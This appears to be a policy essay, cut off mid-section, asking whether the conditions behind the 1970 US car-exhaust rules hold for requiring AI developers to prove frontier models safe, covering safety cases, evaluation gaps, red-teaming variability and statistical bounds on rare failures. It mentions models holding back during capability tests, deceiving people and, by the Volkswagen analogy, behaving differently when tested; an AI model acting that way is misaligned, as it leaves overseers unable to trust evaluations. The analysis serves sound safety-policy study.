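# Whether the conditions that made technology-forcing work hold for AI safety assurance

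## What technology-forcing rules are and why they are proposed for AI

A technology-forcing rule is a legal standard that existing technology cannot meet, which lawmakers or regulators set so that firms will develop technology that can. The best-known example is the US Clean Air Act of 1970, which gave carmakers until the middle of the decade to cut the main pollutants in car exhaust by about 90%. Since 2023 some writers on AI policy have proposed a similar rule for the most capable AI systems. Developers would have to show that a system is safe before they train or release it, although nobody yet knows how to show this. Whether such a rule could work depends on how far the conditions that made the 1970 law succeed, to the extent that it did, also hold for AI safety.

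Economists justify technology-forcing rules by the costs that a product imposes on people who neither make nor use it. Gerard and Lave (2007), in *Experiments in technology forcing*, describe the strategy as a way to put those costs back on the producer or the user. A tax could do that too, but a forcing rule differs in that it commits the government to a result before anyone can deliver it.

### Forcing and following

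The more cautious kind of rule requires a technology only after it has been invented. Miller and Solomon (2009), in *A Brief History of Technology-Forcing Motor Vehicle Regulations*, call this approach technology-following. California tried it with car exhaust in the early 1960s. The state would require pollution controls on new cars only after its regulators had certified two devices that worked at a reasonable cost. It wanted two because a single device would have given its inventor a monopoly. The approach gave carmakers a reason to keep quiet about their own progress, since the controls would not become compulsory until somebody succeeded.

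In March 1964 the major carmakers told California that they could not meet its exhaust standard before 1967. In June the state certified four devices, all from independent manufacturers, which brought the requirement forward to 1966. By August the carmakers had found that they could meet the earlier date with their own engine modifications. They used none of the four devices, and many of the independent developers left the field. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the carmakers, alleging that they had conspired since 1953 to eliminate competition in pollution control. The case ended in a consent judgment, without a trial.

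Rules that require the "best available technology" have a similar weakness. Lee, Hounshell and Veloso (2007), in *Innovation and Technology Policy*, point out that firms under such rules generally earn no financial reward for research that advances the technology. In Congress, the experience of the 1960s prompted Senator Edmund Muskie, who led the 1970 legislation, to argue that protecting health might mean asking industries "to do what seems to be impossible at the present time", as Miller and Solomon record.

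### The exhaust standards of 1970

A forcing rule has five parts: a target, a measurement, a deadline, a penalty and a waiver. The law that the U.S. Congress (1970) passed has all five. Its targets were to cut carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons (mostly unburnt fuel) by at least 90% from the levels that the law allowed in 1970 car models, and nitrogen oxides to 90% below the average that regulators measured in 1971 models. Lee and colleagues give the resulting limits as 3.4 grams per mile for carbon monoxide, 0.41 for hydrocarbons and 0.4 for nitrogen oxides. This was a performance standard, a rule that sets the required result and lets the firm choose how to achieve it.

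The deadline was the 1975 model year for the first two pollutants and 1976 for nitrogen oxides. The law gave the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) 180 days to prescribe a test method. A carmaker needed a certificate of conformity before it could sell a new car, and selling without one carried a penalty of up to $10,000 per car.

A waiver is a legal release from a standard or a postponement of its deadline. Congress kept this one narrow by letting the head of the EPA suspend the deadline for only one year, and only after finding that the suspension was essential to the public interest, that the carmaker had tried in good faith to meet the standard, and that the technology was not available in time. The carmaker had to establish the last point, and its claim could not contradict a separate study by the National Academy of Sciences. If the agency granted the suspension, it still had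 to set an interim limit as strict as available technology allowed.

The deadline was still postponed. Five carmakers applied for the extra year in 1972, and William Ruckelshaus, the EPA's first administrator, refused them all. A federal appeals court sent four of the cases back in February 1973, reasoning that wrongly refusing the extra year could do more damage than wrongly granting it. Ruckelshaus partly gave way that April. The Senate Committee on Public Works' *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency* (1973) sets out his reasoning. Cars for California, about a tenth of the national market, would face interim limits strict enough to require catalytic converters, which turn pollutants in the exhaust into less harmful gases. The limits would be looser elsewhere, so that manufacturers could learn to mass-produce converters without risking their whole output.

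More postponements followed in 1974, 1975 and 1977. According to the EPA's timeline, *Milestones*, the final dates were 1980 for hydrocarbons and 1981 for the other two pollutants, and Congress loosened the nitrogen oxide limit from 0.4 to 1 gram per mile. New cars first met the amended standards in 1981.

The converters came much sooner. *Case Study of the Innovation Process* (Dexter, 1979), a report for the US Department of Transportation, found them on all of General Motors' 1975 cars, 75% of Chrysler's, 70% of Ford's and a third of American Motors'. A March 1975 *Science* article by Constance Holden, which Muskie had reprinted in the Congressional Record's *Clean Air Act* (1975), put the General Motors figure at 85% and credited converters with bringing emissions 83% of the way to the final goal. Although the law missed its dates by five or six years, it put converters on most new American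 cars within five years.

### What it would mean to show that an AI system is safe

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. People fear that such models could help someone mount cyberattacks or build biological weapons, or could act in ways that their developers cannot control. The last danger concerns alignment, which is whether a system's aims and behaviour match what its developers and users intend, including in situations nobody tested. Alignment in untested situations is hard to check because developers learn about a model largely through evaluations, which are tests of what it can do or tends to do, and an evaluation covers only the situations its designers thought to include.

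Safety assurance is evidence strong enough to justify confidence that a system will not cause unacceptable harm. Under the principle of affirmative safety, the developer must supply that evidence, and regulators need not show that the system is dangerous. Drug approval works roughly this way. Carpenter and Ezell examine it as a model for frontier AI in *An FDA for AI?*, though they doubt that a simple copy would fit.

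The usual way to show this is with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The nuclear power and aviation industries already use them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four components: an objective, the arguments that the system meets it, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which they hold. In the paper's example, the developer must show that the yearly probability of the model causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths is below one in ten million. The argument is that the model is not capable of such harm even if it tried, and the evidence is mostly evaluations of dangerous capabilities.

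That argument no longer works once a model has the capabilities. The developer must then argue that its safeguards will hold or that the model will not use its capabilities to cause a catastrophe. Buhl and colleagues write that nobody yet knows how to reliably assure the safety of such systems. They also say there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work even in older industries, although most practitioners there think they do.

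### The proposal

Miotti (2023), in *Taking control*, wrote one of the plainest versions of the AI rule ahead of that year's AI Safety Summit in Britain. The plan sorts AI development by the computing power used in training. Small projects would proceed as before. No company could train a model above a ceiling, initially 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations, and only a single international institution might be allowed to. In the band just below the ceiling, a company would have to convince a regulator that the risk of human extinction was acceptably low, using evidence that government inspectors had checked, both before building the system and before releasing it.

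Miotti suggests that a developer might have to show that it understands how the system reaches its conclusions, that it can stop the system from ever producing certain content, and that breaking the safeguards would cost an attacker more than, say, $100,000. At a minimum, the developer would need compelling evidence that the system will not deceive people on its own initiative. These are only illustrations, because in practice AI experts "do not know how to show affirmative safety". Companies may have to explore novel approaches to satisfy the regulator, and this expectation makes the licensing scheme technology-forcing.

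Miotti argues against leaving the matter to the companies, partly because of the voluntary policies they had begun to adopt in 2023. These policies let development continue until tests show that a model is dangerous, and a company may set its commitments aside if it judges that a competitor poses too great a risk. This leaves room for race pressure, the incentive to cut safety work because a rival may get ahead.

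Miotti's plan has a target of sorts and a severe penalty, since a company that fails cannot build its system. Unlike the 1970 law, it has no agreed measurement and no deadline in the ordinary sense. Carmakers could go on selling cars for years while they looked for an answer, whereas Miotti's plan would bar each company from building its system from the first day until it found the evidence. A legislature could soften this by setting a deadline in a future year or by applying the requirement at a later stage. *The case for mandatory pre-deployment safety audits*, a more recent proposal, takes the second approach, with a defined safety standard, an independent audit before release, and a regulator with power to block a model that falls short.

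American law has not gone this far. In 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, counted three states with statutes on frontier safety frameworks, which are developers' own plans for assessing and reducing risk. Such statutes require developers to have a plan, but they do not require a result that is currently out of reach. ARI also reports that the Trump administration regularly prevents releases of frontier models on criteria it has not specified, which amounts to a penalty without a published target. Federal legislation is under discussion. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes a White House executive order, a blueprint from the AI company OpenAI and a bipartisan draft bill, all from one week in June.

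### "Not technologically possible"

It seems unreasonable to require by law what nobody knows how to do, and carmakers made this objection in 1970. That September, E. N. Cole of General Motors wrote to Senator Muskie that the emissions cuts were "not technologically possible within the time frame required" (letter in the Congressional Record's *National Air Quality Standards Act of 1970*, 1970). According to Autocar's *When American cars swapped muscle for MPG*, Ford said the bill "could prevent continued production of automobiles" after 1 January 1975.

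Production continued. In June 1976 California's air regulator announced test results for a Volvo with a more advanced converter, which Dexter reproduces: 0.20 grams of hydrocarbons per mile, 2.8 of carbon monoxide and 0.17 of nitrogen oxides. All three figures were below the original limits, which the US industry was then still fighting as impossible, and the car used less fuel than dirtier Volvos on sale in other states. By May 1977, according to the Congressional Record's *Auto Emissions Fact Sheet* (1977), every US carmaker had said it could meet the final limits in the Senate's new bill. The industry's forecasts of side effects had fared no better. Chrysler had testified that the 1975 standards would cost fuel, and its 1975 cars gained 12% in fuel economy. (Muskie put the fact sheet into the record to support that bill, so its choice of examples is not neutral.)

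Applied to AI, the argument is that a company's claims about what is impossible are unreliable when it profits from being believed, and that the company will not search hard for a solution until its right to sell depends on finding one. On this view, Miotti's concession does not weaken the proposal, because every technology-forcing rule is set before anyone knows how to meet it.

I think this is a good argument against taking a developer's word for it. It is weaker as a reason to expect success.

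Cole's claim covered only mass-produced cars by 1975, which is narrower than its reputation suggests, and the same letter reported very low emissions from experimental cars. Because the original limits were postponed, the claim was never fully tested. The EPA did certify a Honda engine in December 1972 as meeting the original 1975 standards, so the deadline was achievable for some cars. But General Motors, in its own account of the period, complained that the law had in effect moved the federal goals for 1980 forward to 1975. The industry complied in roughly 1980, so the carmakers were wrong that the limits could not be met, but their view of the timing was more accurate.

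The people describing the difficulty also have different motives. Cole had cars to sell, so he had a reason to exaggerate it. Miotti and Buhl and colleagues, who acknowledge that nobody can yet show a frontier model to be safe, have no obvious reason to do so. Miotti wants the rule, and Buhl and colleagues favour safety cases and work at a research centre. The car industry's history is therefore not enough reason to dismiss what they say. However, they are describing present knowledge, which doesn't settle what a determined search would find.

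Nor did forcing always work on the carmakers themselves. Gerard and Lave compare the exhaust limits with a federal airbag mandate of 1969, which fell on the same companies, and airbags did not become compulsory for nearly 20 years. A forcing rule evidently needs more than a demanding target. The comparison with AI turns on six conditions:

- A usable measurement: a test that a product can pass or fail and that tracks the harm.
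- An engineering path: a known series of steps from present technology to compliance, with no theoretical obstacle in the way.
- Firms able to innovate: the regulated companies, or supplier firms that sell them compliance technology.
- A stable target: a standard that holds still long enough for research to reach it.
- A market that firms cannot leave: selling elsewhere, or moving away, costs more than complying.
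- A tolerable cost of delay: the public can bear the harm that continues while the deadline slips.

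## Which conditions past cases support, and how strong the evidence is

Most of the evidence for conditions like these comes from American pollution law, and much of it concerns the car industry. Researchers generally agree that strict rules can make firms innovate. They agree less on why some rules work and others fail, which we would need to know to apply the evidence to a new field such as AI safety assurance.

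### One industry under two rules

Lee and colleagues call the exhaust and airbag rules close to an ideal "natural experiment" because both applied to the same carmakers at about the same time, and a new federal agency enforced each one. The carmakers had the same engineers, money and dislike of regulation in both cases, so these factors can't easily explain why the results differed.

The airbag rule was clear. It required that a dummy 5 feet 9 inches tall come through a frontal crash at up to 30 miles per hour without specified injuries, and that the protection work without anyone fastening a belt. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) set deadlines of July 1973 for front seats and July 1974 for the rest. General Motors also had a working product. It fitted airbags to 1,000 Chevrolets for the 1973 model year, ordered 100,000 sensor systems and offered airbags as an option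 on some 1974 models. It sold about 10,000 by 1976 and then stopped selling them. Ford preferred an interlock, which stops a car from starting until its occupants buckle up. NHTSA had accepted interlocks as an alternative in 1971. Airbags came back as standard equipment only in 1988, at Chrysler.

Gerard and Lave attribute the difference to politics and to how the agencies carried out the rules, not to the complexity or cost of the two technologies. Lee and colleagues summarise an earlier version of the argument, which focuses on who could grant a delay. NHTSA could postpone its own standard, whereas the EPA needed an act of Congress for any delay beyond its one-year suspension, so carmakers had more to gain from fighting NHTSA. The same reasoning may apply within the exhaust case. Hudson, in *Regulator credibility*, reports a suggestion from Gerard and Lave's 2005 work that Chrysler held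 back on research because it doubted the EPA would enforce the law, while General Motors and Ford invested heavily.

Other explanations fit the same facts. Mashaw and Harfst stress the courts, which struck down enough of NHTSA's rules, and approved enough of its recalls of defective cars, that by the mid-1980s the agency had largely stopped making rules. Lee and colleagues object that Gerard and Lave treat the technology as a "black box". They argue that the introduction of a first airbag or catalytic converter does not show how much joint work carmakers and suppliers still had to do. Customer demand also seems to have mattered, since few people bought airbags even though a car with airbags did not need the unpopular interlock.

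Two cases are too few to tell which of the four explanations is right, and all four may be partly right. The comparison does show that a physical test, a working prototype and capable firms are not sufficient, because the airbag rule had all three and still failed. Of the six conditions, the rule most plausibly lacked a stable target.

### What the patent counts show

Lee, Veloso and Hounshell (*Linking Induced Technological Change, Competitiveness and Environmental Regulation*, 2007) tried to measure the response to the exhaust rules directly. They searched US patent records by keyword and patent class, discarded irrelevant results, and found 2,098 successful exhaust-control patent applications by firms between 1970 and 1998. Applications rose sharply in the early 1970s, fell from the middle of the decade, and stayed below 50 a year until the late 1980s, when they began to rise again.

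Lee and colleagues measured how strict the rules were by the estimated cost of the control devices on a new car, usually with a one-year delay. They used an exponential model to estimate how patenting changed with that cost in each period, controlling for the total number of automotive patents. One more unit of cost was associated with about 6% more patents in 1970–73 (coefficient 0.061) and 0.3% more in 1990–93 (0.003). Both coefficients are statistically significant, and each period included a major new law. In most other periods the coefficient is indistinguishable from zero, and for 1978–81 it is slightly negative (−0.009).

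Lee and colleagues think the negative figure may reflect the 1977 postponement, which eased the pressure on the industry. That explanation supports the condition of a stable target. They also say the industry may already have finished developing the more advanced three-way converter by then, in which case the figure would not support that condition.

The timing of the two bursts is good evidence that the laws prompted research, but the size of the coefficients is less reliable. The cost figure varies by year but not by firm, and Lee and colleagues assumed it stayed the same from 1970 to 1972. The large estimate for the early 1970s therefore rests on very few distinct values, so it is weak evidence for their conclusion that the stricter law had the larger effect.

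Their companion study, which compares exhaust with safety, shows a deeper problem with using patents as a measure. Lee and colleagues counted 2,108 exhaust patents and 6,357 safety patents between 1968 and 1998. Both series rose in the 1970s, fell in the 1980s and rose again in the 1990s. Higher compliance costs went with more safety patents, particularly airbag patents. For exhaust patents, they found no significant link over the whole period. They reasonably attribute this to the 1980s, when no new exhaust limits prompted research. Even so, patenting was more clearly linked to compliance costs under the safety rule, which failed, than under the exhaust rule, which succeeded. Patents record attempts to invent, and firms can invent a great deal without installing any of it in the cars they sell. Lee and colleagues also note that firms do not patent every invention and that patents vary widely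 in quality.

A later paper, *Forcing technological change* (Lee, Veloso and colleagues, 2010), added interviews with experts, engineers' conference papers and learning curves, which track how a technology improves or gets cheaper as firms gain experience with it. It concluded that the strict standards both prompted innovation and steered its direction, with suppliers leading in the 1970s and carmakers gradually taking over. The extra sources make the history more convincing, but they don't add another case, since all three papers concern one industry in one country.

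Taylor et al. (2005) studied scrubbers, which remove sulphur dioxide from power plant smokestacks, and found that regulation stimulated invention more than public spending on research did. Even expected regulation had an effect. More recently, UCLA Anderson Review's *Strict Emissions Rules in China Spur Automotive Innovations* describes a working paper by Yiting Deng and colleagues, who found that tough Chinese emissions standards led to more car-related patents.

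The American exhaust case has no group of similar firms that escaped the rule, because every company selling cars in the United States faced the 1970 limits. Europe's carbon market covers only installations that meet set criteria, so researchers could use the criteria to isolate its effect. *Environmental Policy and Directed Technological Change* (2016) estimates that the market raised low-carbon patenting by as much as 10% among the firms it covered, and by nearly 1% across Europe. These figures are weak evidence about technology-forcing, because a carbon market puts a price on pollution without requiring a technology that nobody has yet. They do show how modest an effect can look when the comparison is good.

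### Hart's twelve conditions

David Hart, a policy scholar at George Mason University and a fellow of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, surveyed this literature for policymakers in *When Does Environmental Regulation Stimulate Technological Innovation?* (Hart 2018). He arrived at twelve conditions, each of which makes an innovative response to regulation more likely. Two concern the technology, three the industry, and seven the regulator or the government behind it.

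| Concerns | Hart's condition | A case he gives | Counterpart among the six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | Firms expect compliance to be expensive | Chemical makers with exempt products had little reason to develop safer ones | None |
| Technology | Some firms see promising technical routes | Makers of ozone-depleting coolants saw that substitutes could go into existing air conditioners | Engineering path |
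| Industry | Firms have resources to spare | Toyota could afford to gamble on a hybrid car | Firms able to innovate |
| Industry | Firms face competition, but not so much that they cannot afford research | Detroit's carmakers moved slowly until a new supplier introduced the converter | Firms able to innovate |
| Industry | Firms have few options for moving abroad | Multinationals often design for the strictest market | A market that firms cannot leave |
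| Regulator | Higher authorities are unlikely to make the regulator relax | Environmental rules in California have support from both parties | Stable target |
| Regulator | Enforcement is legitimate and credible | Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with devices that recognised an emissions test | Usable measurement and stable target, in part |
| Regulator | Technology policy complements the rule | The EPA helped pay for three pilot plants to test competing scrubbers | None |
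| Regulator | The rule sets a performance standard | Studies across countries link such standards to more innovation | Usable measurement, in part |
| Regulator | Regulator and industry exchange information openly | The Obama administration and carmakers negotiated fuel-economy rules step by step | None |
| Regulator | The regulator understands the industry well | The US drug regulator built up expertise over decades | None |
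| Regulator | Industry expects the rule to tighten over time | Makers of cooling equipment budgeted $5 billion for new refrigerants before limits arrived | Stable target |

Hart warns that no condition or combination of conditions guarantees success. In a later version, ITIF's *When Does Environmental Regulation Stimulate Technological Innovation?*, he adds that the literature does not suggest that all twelve conditions must be present.

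Technology-forcing has sometimes worked without one of these conditions and sometimes failed with one in place. Scrubbers improved under a rule that in practice required scrubbers, so a performance standard is not necessary. Catalytic converters came into use even though Congress relaxed the exhaust deadlines more than once. California had unusually strong political support for its environmental rules, but according to Hart, its 1990 mandate for zero-emission cars led to a decade of lobbying and litigation and few new vehicles. Carmakers saw no affordable way to comply. A performance standard also does little if it is lax. American fuel-economy rules in the 1990s and 2000s were so loose that carmakers used better engines to sell heavier and more powerful cars.

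Two of the six conditions for the comparison with AI have no full counterpart on Hart's list. One is a usable measurement, which performance standards and credible enforcement both require. Hart does not list it separately, probably because environmental regulators usually have some instrument that measures the pollutant. Even environmental measurement has limits. Van Benthem, an economist at the Wharton School, notes that no economically viable technology can accurately measure individual vehicles' emissions at scale, and that governments rely on standards for new cars instead of taxing what each car emits.

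The other condition is that the harm from delay must be tolerable. Hart asks whether firms will innovate, but not how much harm the public suffers while they try. His advice to be "patient but vigilant", and to loosen schedules when appropriate, makes sense only if the public can tolerate the wait. Patent counts can't test this condition, because it concerns whether the gamble is worth taking. A rule that eventually succeeds could still fail the condition if the public suffers too much harm in the meantime.

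The comparison leaves out four of Hart's conditions. The expectation of high costs hardly needs testing, because a standard beyond the reach of existing technology will nearly always look expensive. The other three are research funding, open exchange of information and a knowledgeable regulator. A government can at least partly supply these after it has decided to regulate, so they reveal less about whether a field suits a forcing rule, though they can still determine how well the rule works. Vinsel's *Establishing the State of the Art* describes how the EPA carried out its own technology assessments before it ruled on the carmakers' requests for more time. A regulator of frontier AI would face similar requests and would need some way to check them.

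### How much weight the cases can bear

Twelve conditions, each present or absent, make 4,096 possible combinations, but the literature has only a few well-studied cases. Larger datasets haven't settled matters. *Environmental Regulation and Technological Innovation*, a set of slides by Hart (2018), cites a review by Mark Cohen and Adeline Tubb of more than 2,000 estimates of how environmental rules affect competitiveness. The estimates differed considerably, even on whether the effect was positive or negative.

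It is unclear which cases count as successes. The exhaust law now looks like one, but at the time, Resources for the Future's *Clean Air Amendments of 1977* described unmet standards and enforcement tied up in court. Assessments of California's zero-emission mandate also differ. Hart uses it as an example of overreach, while Lee and colleagues credit it with stimulating both electric cars and very clean hybrids, though they acknowledge that California had to revise it. Researchers looking for the conditions of success will therefore get different answers depending on which judgments they start from and when those judgments were made.

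The choice of cases also biases the evidence. People write about the catalytic converter because it worked and about airbags because the fight was bitter. They have less reason to write about the many rules that firms met with equipment they could already buy. According to *Radical Technology-Forcing*, a law review article, industry met nearly all of the first round of standards it examines, and most of the second, by adding existing technology at the end of the pipe. Laws with ambitious language often don't force any new technology. If researchers study mainly the memorable successes, they may also mistake a common feature of regulation for a cause of success, since failures that got less attention may have had the same feature.

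Hindsight makes the condition of an engineering path especially hard to judge. Once converters were on the road, it was easy to say that a path had existed. Forecasts are poor guides, and Popp (2019) reports that the forecast costs of environmental rules often exceed the actual costs. But some evidence was available beforehand, such as the experimental cars mentioned in General Motors' letter to Muskie. Before setting a date, a regulator can look for an experimental product that already comes close to the standard, which is better evidence of a path than the industry's opinion.

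Even when a technology-forcing rule is followed by clear success, it can be hard to tell how much of that success the rule caused. A 2016 history of car electronics from the Washington Center for Equitable Growth concludes that regulation got carmakers to start work on emissions, which they were unlikely to do otherwise. After that, innovation "gained a life of its own" as engineers used computers to control combustion in the 1980s and 1990s. Cheap computing would have reached cars eventually without the rule. The rule therefore probably deserves most of the credit for the first catalytic converters and a smaller share for later progress.

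The evidence is too limited to estimate the probability that a forcing rule for AI would succeed. Hart limits his conclusions to environmental rules in the United States, thinks they might extend to health and safety rules, and doubts that they apply in other countries. Frontier AI differs more from US environmental regulation than either of those does.

A condition can still carry over to AI if the reason behind it does. A deadline makes firms spend more on research, but extra spending produces a technology only where lack of effort was the obstacle. That should be as true of software as of vehicle emissions controls, so the need for an engineering path should transfer well. The need for a stable target has a similar basis, because a firm that expects the rule to collapse has little reason to invest in meeting it. The condition about leaving the market transfers less easily. Hart finds that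 multinationals often build to the strictest country's rules instead of moving to countries with weaker ones, but they do this because they expect other countries to catch up, and AI developers may not expect that.

Hart's first advice to policymakers is to study whether the conditions they cannot control favour innovation in their case. For AI safety, that means examining each condition separately, starting with whether there is a test that a developer could pass or fail.

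## A test that can be passed or failed: car exhaust and AI alignment

The 1970 exhaust limits were hard to meet but easy to check. A carmaker could test a car to learn whether it complied, and the EPA could run the same test and get much the same result. A rule on AI safety would need a similar test, and nobody has one for alignment yet.

### How the exhaust test works

A technician puts the car in a laboratory with its driven wheels on rollers, which resist the wheels as a road would. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) specifies that the rollers imitate a smooth, level, dry road with little or no wind. EPA's *Proposed Regulations for Revisions to the Federal Test Procedure* (1995) describes the rest of the test. The room stays between 68 and 86°F. A driver follows a fixed schedule that sets the car's speed from moment to moment, while equipment draws exhaust from the tailpipe, dilutes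 it with air and collects it in a bag. An analyser then measures the concentration of each pollutant in the bag. The laboratory converts these readings into grams per mile, combining a run from a cold start with one from a warm start (the compliance publisher J. J. Keller (2024) reproduces the rule), and the car passes if the result is within the limit.

The driving schedule imitates a commute in Los Angeles. According to the EPA's *Final Technical Report on Aggressive Driving Behavior* (1995), employees of California's vehicle pollution laboratory recorded their trips to and from work in the mid-1960s, using a 1964 Chevrolet fitted with instruments. By trial and error, they found a 12-mile street route near the laboratory that worked the engine in a similar way. In 1970 six EPA drivers took another Chevrolet over the route. The agency threw out one recording because its speed varied much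 more than the rest, and chose the one closest to the average total time from the other five. It then cut that recording to about 7.5 miles, the length of an average trip in Los Angeles. The schedule has applied since the 1972 model year, and the EPA still uses it as "the city test".

Three features made this test usable for a forcing rule. First, it tracked the harm, because the gases in the bag are the ones people breathe in the street. The EPA gave this as a reason for limiting emissions directly instead of prescribing engine parts. Second, the test was repeatable, within limits. EPA's *Final Regulations for Revisions to the Federal Test Procedure* (1996) let laboratories simulate the effect of air conditioning if their nitrogen oxide readings came to at least 85% of those from a full climate chamber. The agency allowed this margin because results vary between tests. An error of that size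 matters little when the law demands a 90% cut. Third, the test applied to every maker and every kind of engine, so a company could not argue that its technology needed a different measure.

### Three things to measure in an AI model

A regulator who wanted an equivalent for AI would have to decide what to measure. The regulator could measure capability, which is what someone can get a model to do, or propensity, which is what the model tends to do when it has a choice. Alignment also depends on what the model would do in situations nobody has tested.

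Capability comes closest to having a usable test. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the usual procedure. Evaluators list the ways a model could cause harm and design proxy tasks, which are safer or simpler stand-ins for the dangerous ones. They then try to get the model to do these tasks. If the model succeeds, the developer withholds it or stops training until the risk is addressed.

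A model's success at a test task is good evidence that it has the ability being tested. Failure proves less, because it is evidence of safety only if three assumptions hold. The evaluators must have thought of every relevant route to harm. The proxy task must be one that any model capable of the real harm could also do. And the evaluators must have drawn out the model's full ability, which they may not have done if their methods were poor or the model held back. Barnett and Thiergart think that developers might be able to justify these assumptions for misuse by people, because evaluators can study what criminals know and developers can give them freer access to the model than criminals would get. They see no clear way to justify the assumptions for a model acting on its own, since it might find a route to harm that no human had considered.

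A failed capability test is therefore more convincing than a passed one, but the tests are still useful. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice make biological weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review that more than 100 experts helped to write (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026).

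Propensity is harder to measure because it depends on the situation. A model may refuse a dangerous request in one conversation and comply in another, so a tester has to estimate a rate over a range of situations. The exhaust test solved this problem by treating one commute as typical. AI has no agreed equivalent, and people use the same model for medical questions, computer programming and companionship.

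Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the difference between how models perform in tests before release and how they perform in real use. They give three reasons for the gap. Many tests do not measure what they are supposed to, for example because a model can use a shortcut to find the right answer to a multiple-choice question. Even a sound test score may not predict behaviour with real users. And testers cannot anticipate every way a model might fail. In one experiment they cite, researchers trained language models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice or endorsing conspiracy theories, but their scores on standard tests stayed about the same.

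Repeatability is also in doubt. In red-teaming, a group of people or automated systems attacks a model to find its weaknesses. Bengio and colleagues report that the results can change considerably with the make-up of the team, its instructions, the number of rounds and the tools available. Two teams could therefore reach different verdicts on the same model. An agreed protocol could reduce this problem, as the fixed schedule did for cars, but only by narrowing the range of situations the test covers.

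Any claim about untested situations has to be inferred from tested ones. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) argues that safety regulation works only where a causal theory supports this inference. Its main example is the crash test. Force equals mass times acceleration, so a car that protects its occupants in a crash at 50 km/h should also protect them at any lower speed, and those speeds don't need separate tests.

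Stanovsky and colleagues say that modern AI models have no theory of this kind behind them. A model learns statistical patterns from its training data by adjusting billions of numbers, and nobody chooses which features it relies on. They imagine a regulator testing a talking toy with a list of safe and dangerous requests. If every dangerous request on the list happens to contain the word "help", a model could get a perfect score by refusing any request containing that word. The regulator couldn't tell from the score that the model would answer a dangerous request that was worded differently.

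They go too far in concluding that nobody can currently know whether a set of tests, however large, predicts a model's future behaviour. If testers could draw their test situations at random from those in which the model will be used, ordinary statistics would support a prediction without any theory of how the model works. Clinical trials work partly in this way, and some drugs are approved even though doctors do not fully understand how they act.

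### How many tests a rare failure needs

Suppose that a model fails with the same probability p each time someone uses it, and that a tester runs n independent trials and sees no failure. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. If p were large, a clean record would be very unlikely. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which the chance of a clean record falls to 5%:

(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05

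For a small p, the left side is very close to e<sup>−pn</sup>. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so pn is about 3 and the bound is about 3/n. After 300 clean trials, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the model fails less than 1% of the time. Showing a failure rate below one in a million takes about 3 million clean trials. If the model fails once, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the same claim takes about 4.7 million trials.

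A failure rate of one in a million is not too strict a standard for a product used this widely. Bengio and colleagues estimate that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems each week. If each of them made one request a week, that rate would still mean at least 700 failures a week. That might be acceptable for rude answers but not for serious help with a weapon. The safety case by Buhl and colleagues uses a far stricter limit, a one-in-ten-million chance of catastrophe per year. Showing by trial alone that a model meets this limit would take about 30 million years of operation without a catastrophe.

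Running 3 million trials is practical if each one is a short question that a computer puts to a model. If each trial is a task that takes the model a day, they add up to more than 8,000 years of running time, although many copies can run at once. A person or program also has to judge every result, and missing half of the failures doubles the number of trials needed. The trials also have to be independent, and 3 million rewordings of 1,000 questions are closer to 1,000 independent trials than to 3 million.

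Money can solve these problems, at least in part. It does much less about a mismatch between the tests and real use. Let q be the share of real use that is unlike anything in the tests. The trials say nothing about that share, so in the worst case the model fails there every time. The bound on the overall failure rate becomes:

(1 − q) × 3/n + q

Here are some values:

| Clean trials (n) | Share of use unlike the tests (q) | Upper bound on failures per million uses |
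|---|---|---|
| 3 million | 0 | 1 |
| 3 million | 0.000001 | 2 |
| 3 million | 0.001 | 1,001 |
| 3 billion | 0.001 | 1,000 |

If q is one in a thousand, the first term adds one failure per million uses to the bound and the second adds 1,000. Running a thousand times as many trials would therefore barely lower the total. To lower the bound to one in a million, the tester would have to know that less than a millionth of real use falls outside the tests. Nobody knows this about a general-purpose model, and it is hard to see how anyone could before release.

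The worst case is deliberately pessimistic, since a model will probably not fail in every unfamiliar situation. If it fails in such situations at a rate of at most r, the second term shrinks to q × r. If q and r are both one in a thousand, the overall bound is about two in a million. But the trials provide no estimate of r, because r is the failure rate in situations they left out. Stanovsky and colleagues are right that the estimate has to come from some understanding of why the model's good behaviour would carry over.

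Cars show why such an understanding matters. In 1992 the EPA, California and the carmakers surveyed how Americans drove. The EPA found that nearly 13% of driving time fell outside the speeds and accelerations in its test schedule, which stopped at 57 miles per hour. The way engines and converters work limits r, so the test still had value, even though the formula with q at 0.13 implies it should have been close to worthless. For example, a converter that cleans the exhaust at 50 miles per hour still works to some extent at 65.

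Even so, the limits were loose. In 1990 California tested ten recent cars under hard acceleration and calculated that adding one 16-second burst to the official test could double the carbon monoxide reading. If a car is 90% cleaner than before and its emissions double, it is still 80% cleaner. If an AI model behaves well in 99.9% of its uses but helps to cause a catastrophe in one of the others, no comparable gain remains.

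### Volkswagen

The calculation so far is based on the assumption that a product behaves the same way in a test as in the same situation outside it, but Volkswagen's diesel cars behaved differently.

The discovery began when the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, wanted to show European lawmakers that diesel cars could meet strict limits on nitrogen oxides, since cars sold in the United States apparently already did. In November 2012 it asked for proposals to test some of those cars. A team at West Virginia University got the job with a budget of about $69,000, one member recalls in his slides (Thiruvengadam, 2019, *WVU Emissions Research and the VW Saga*). The team tested a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5.

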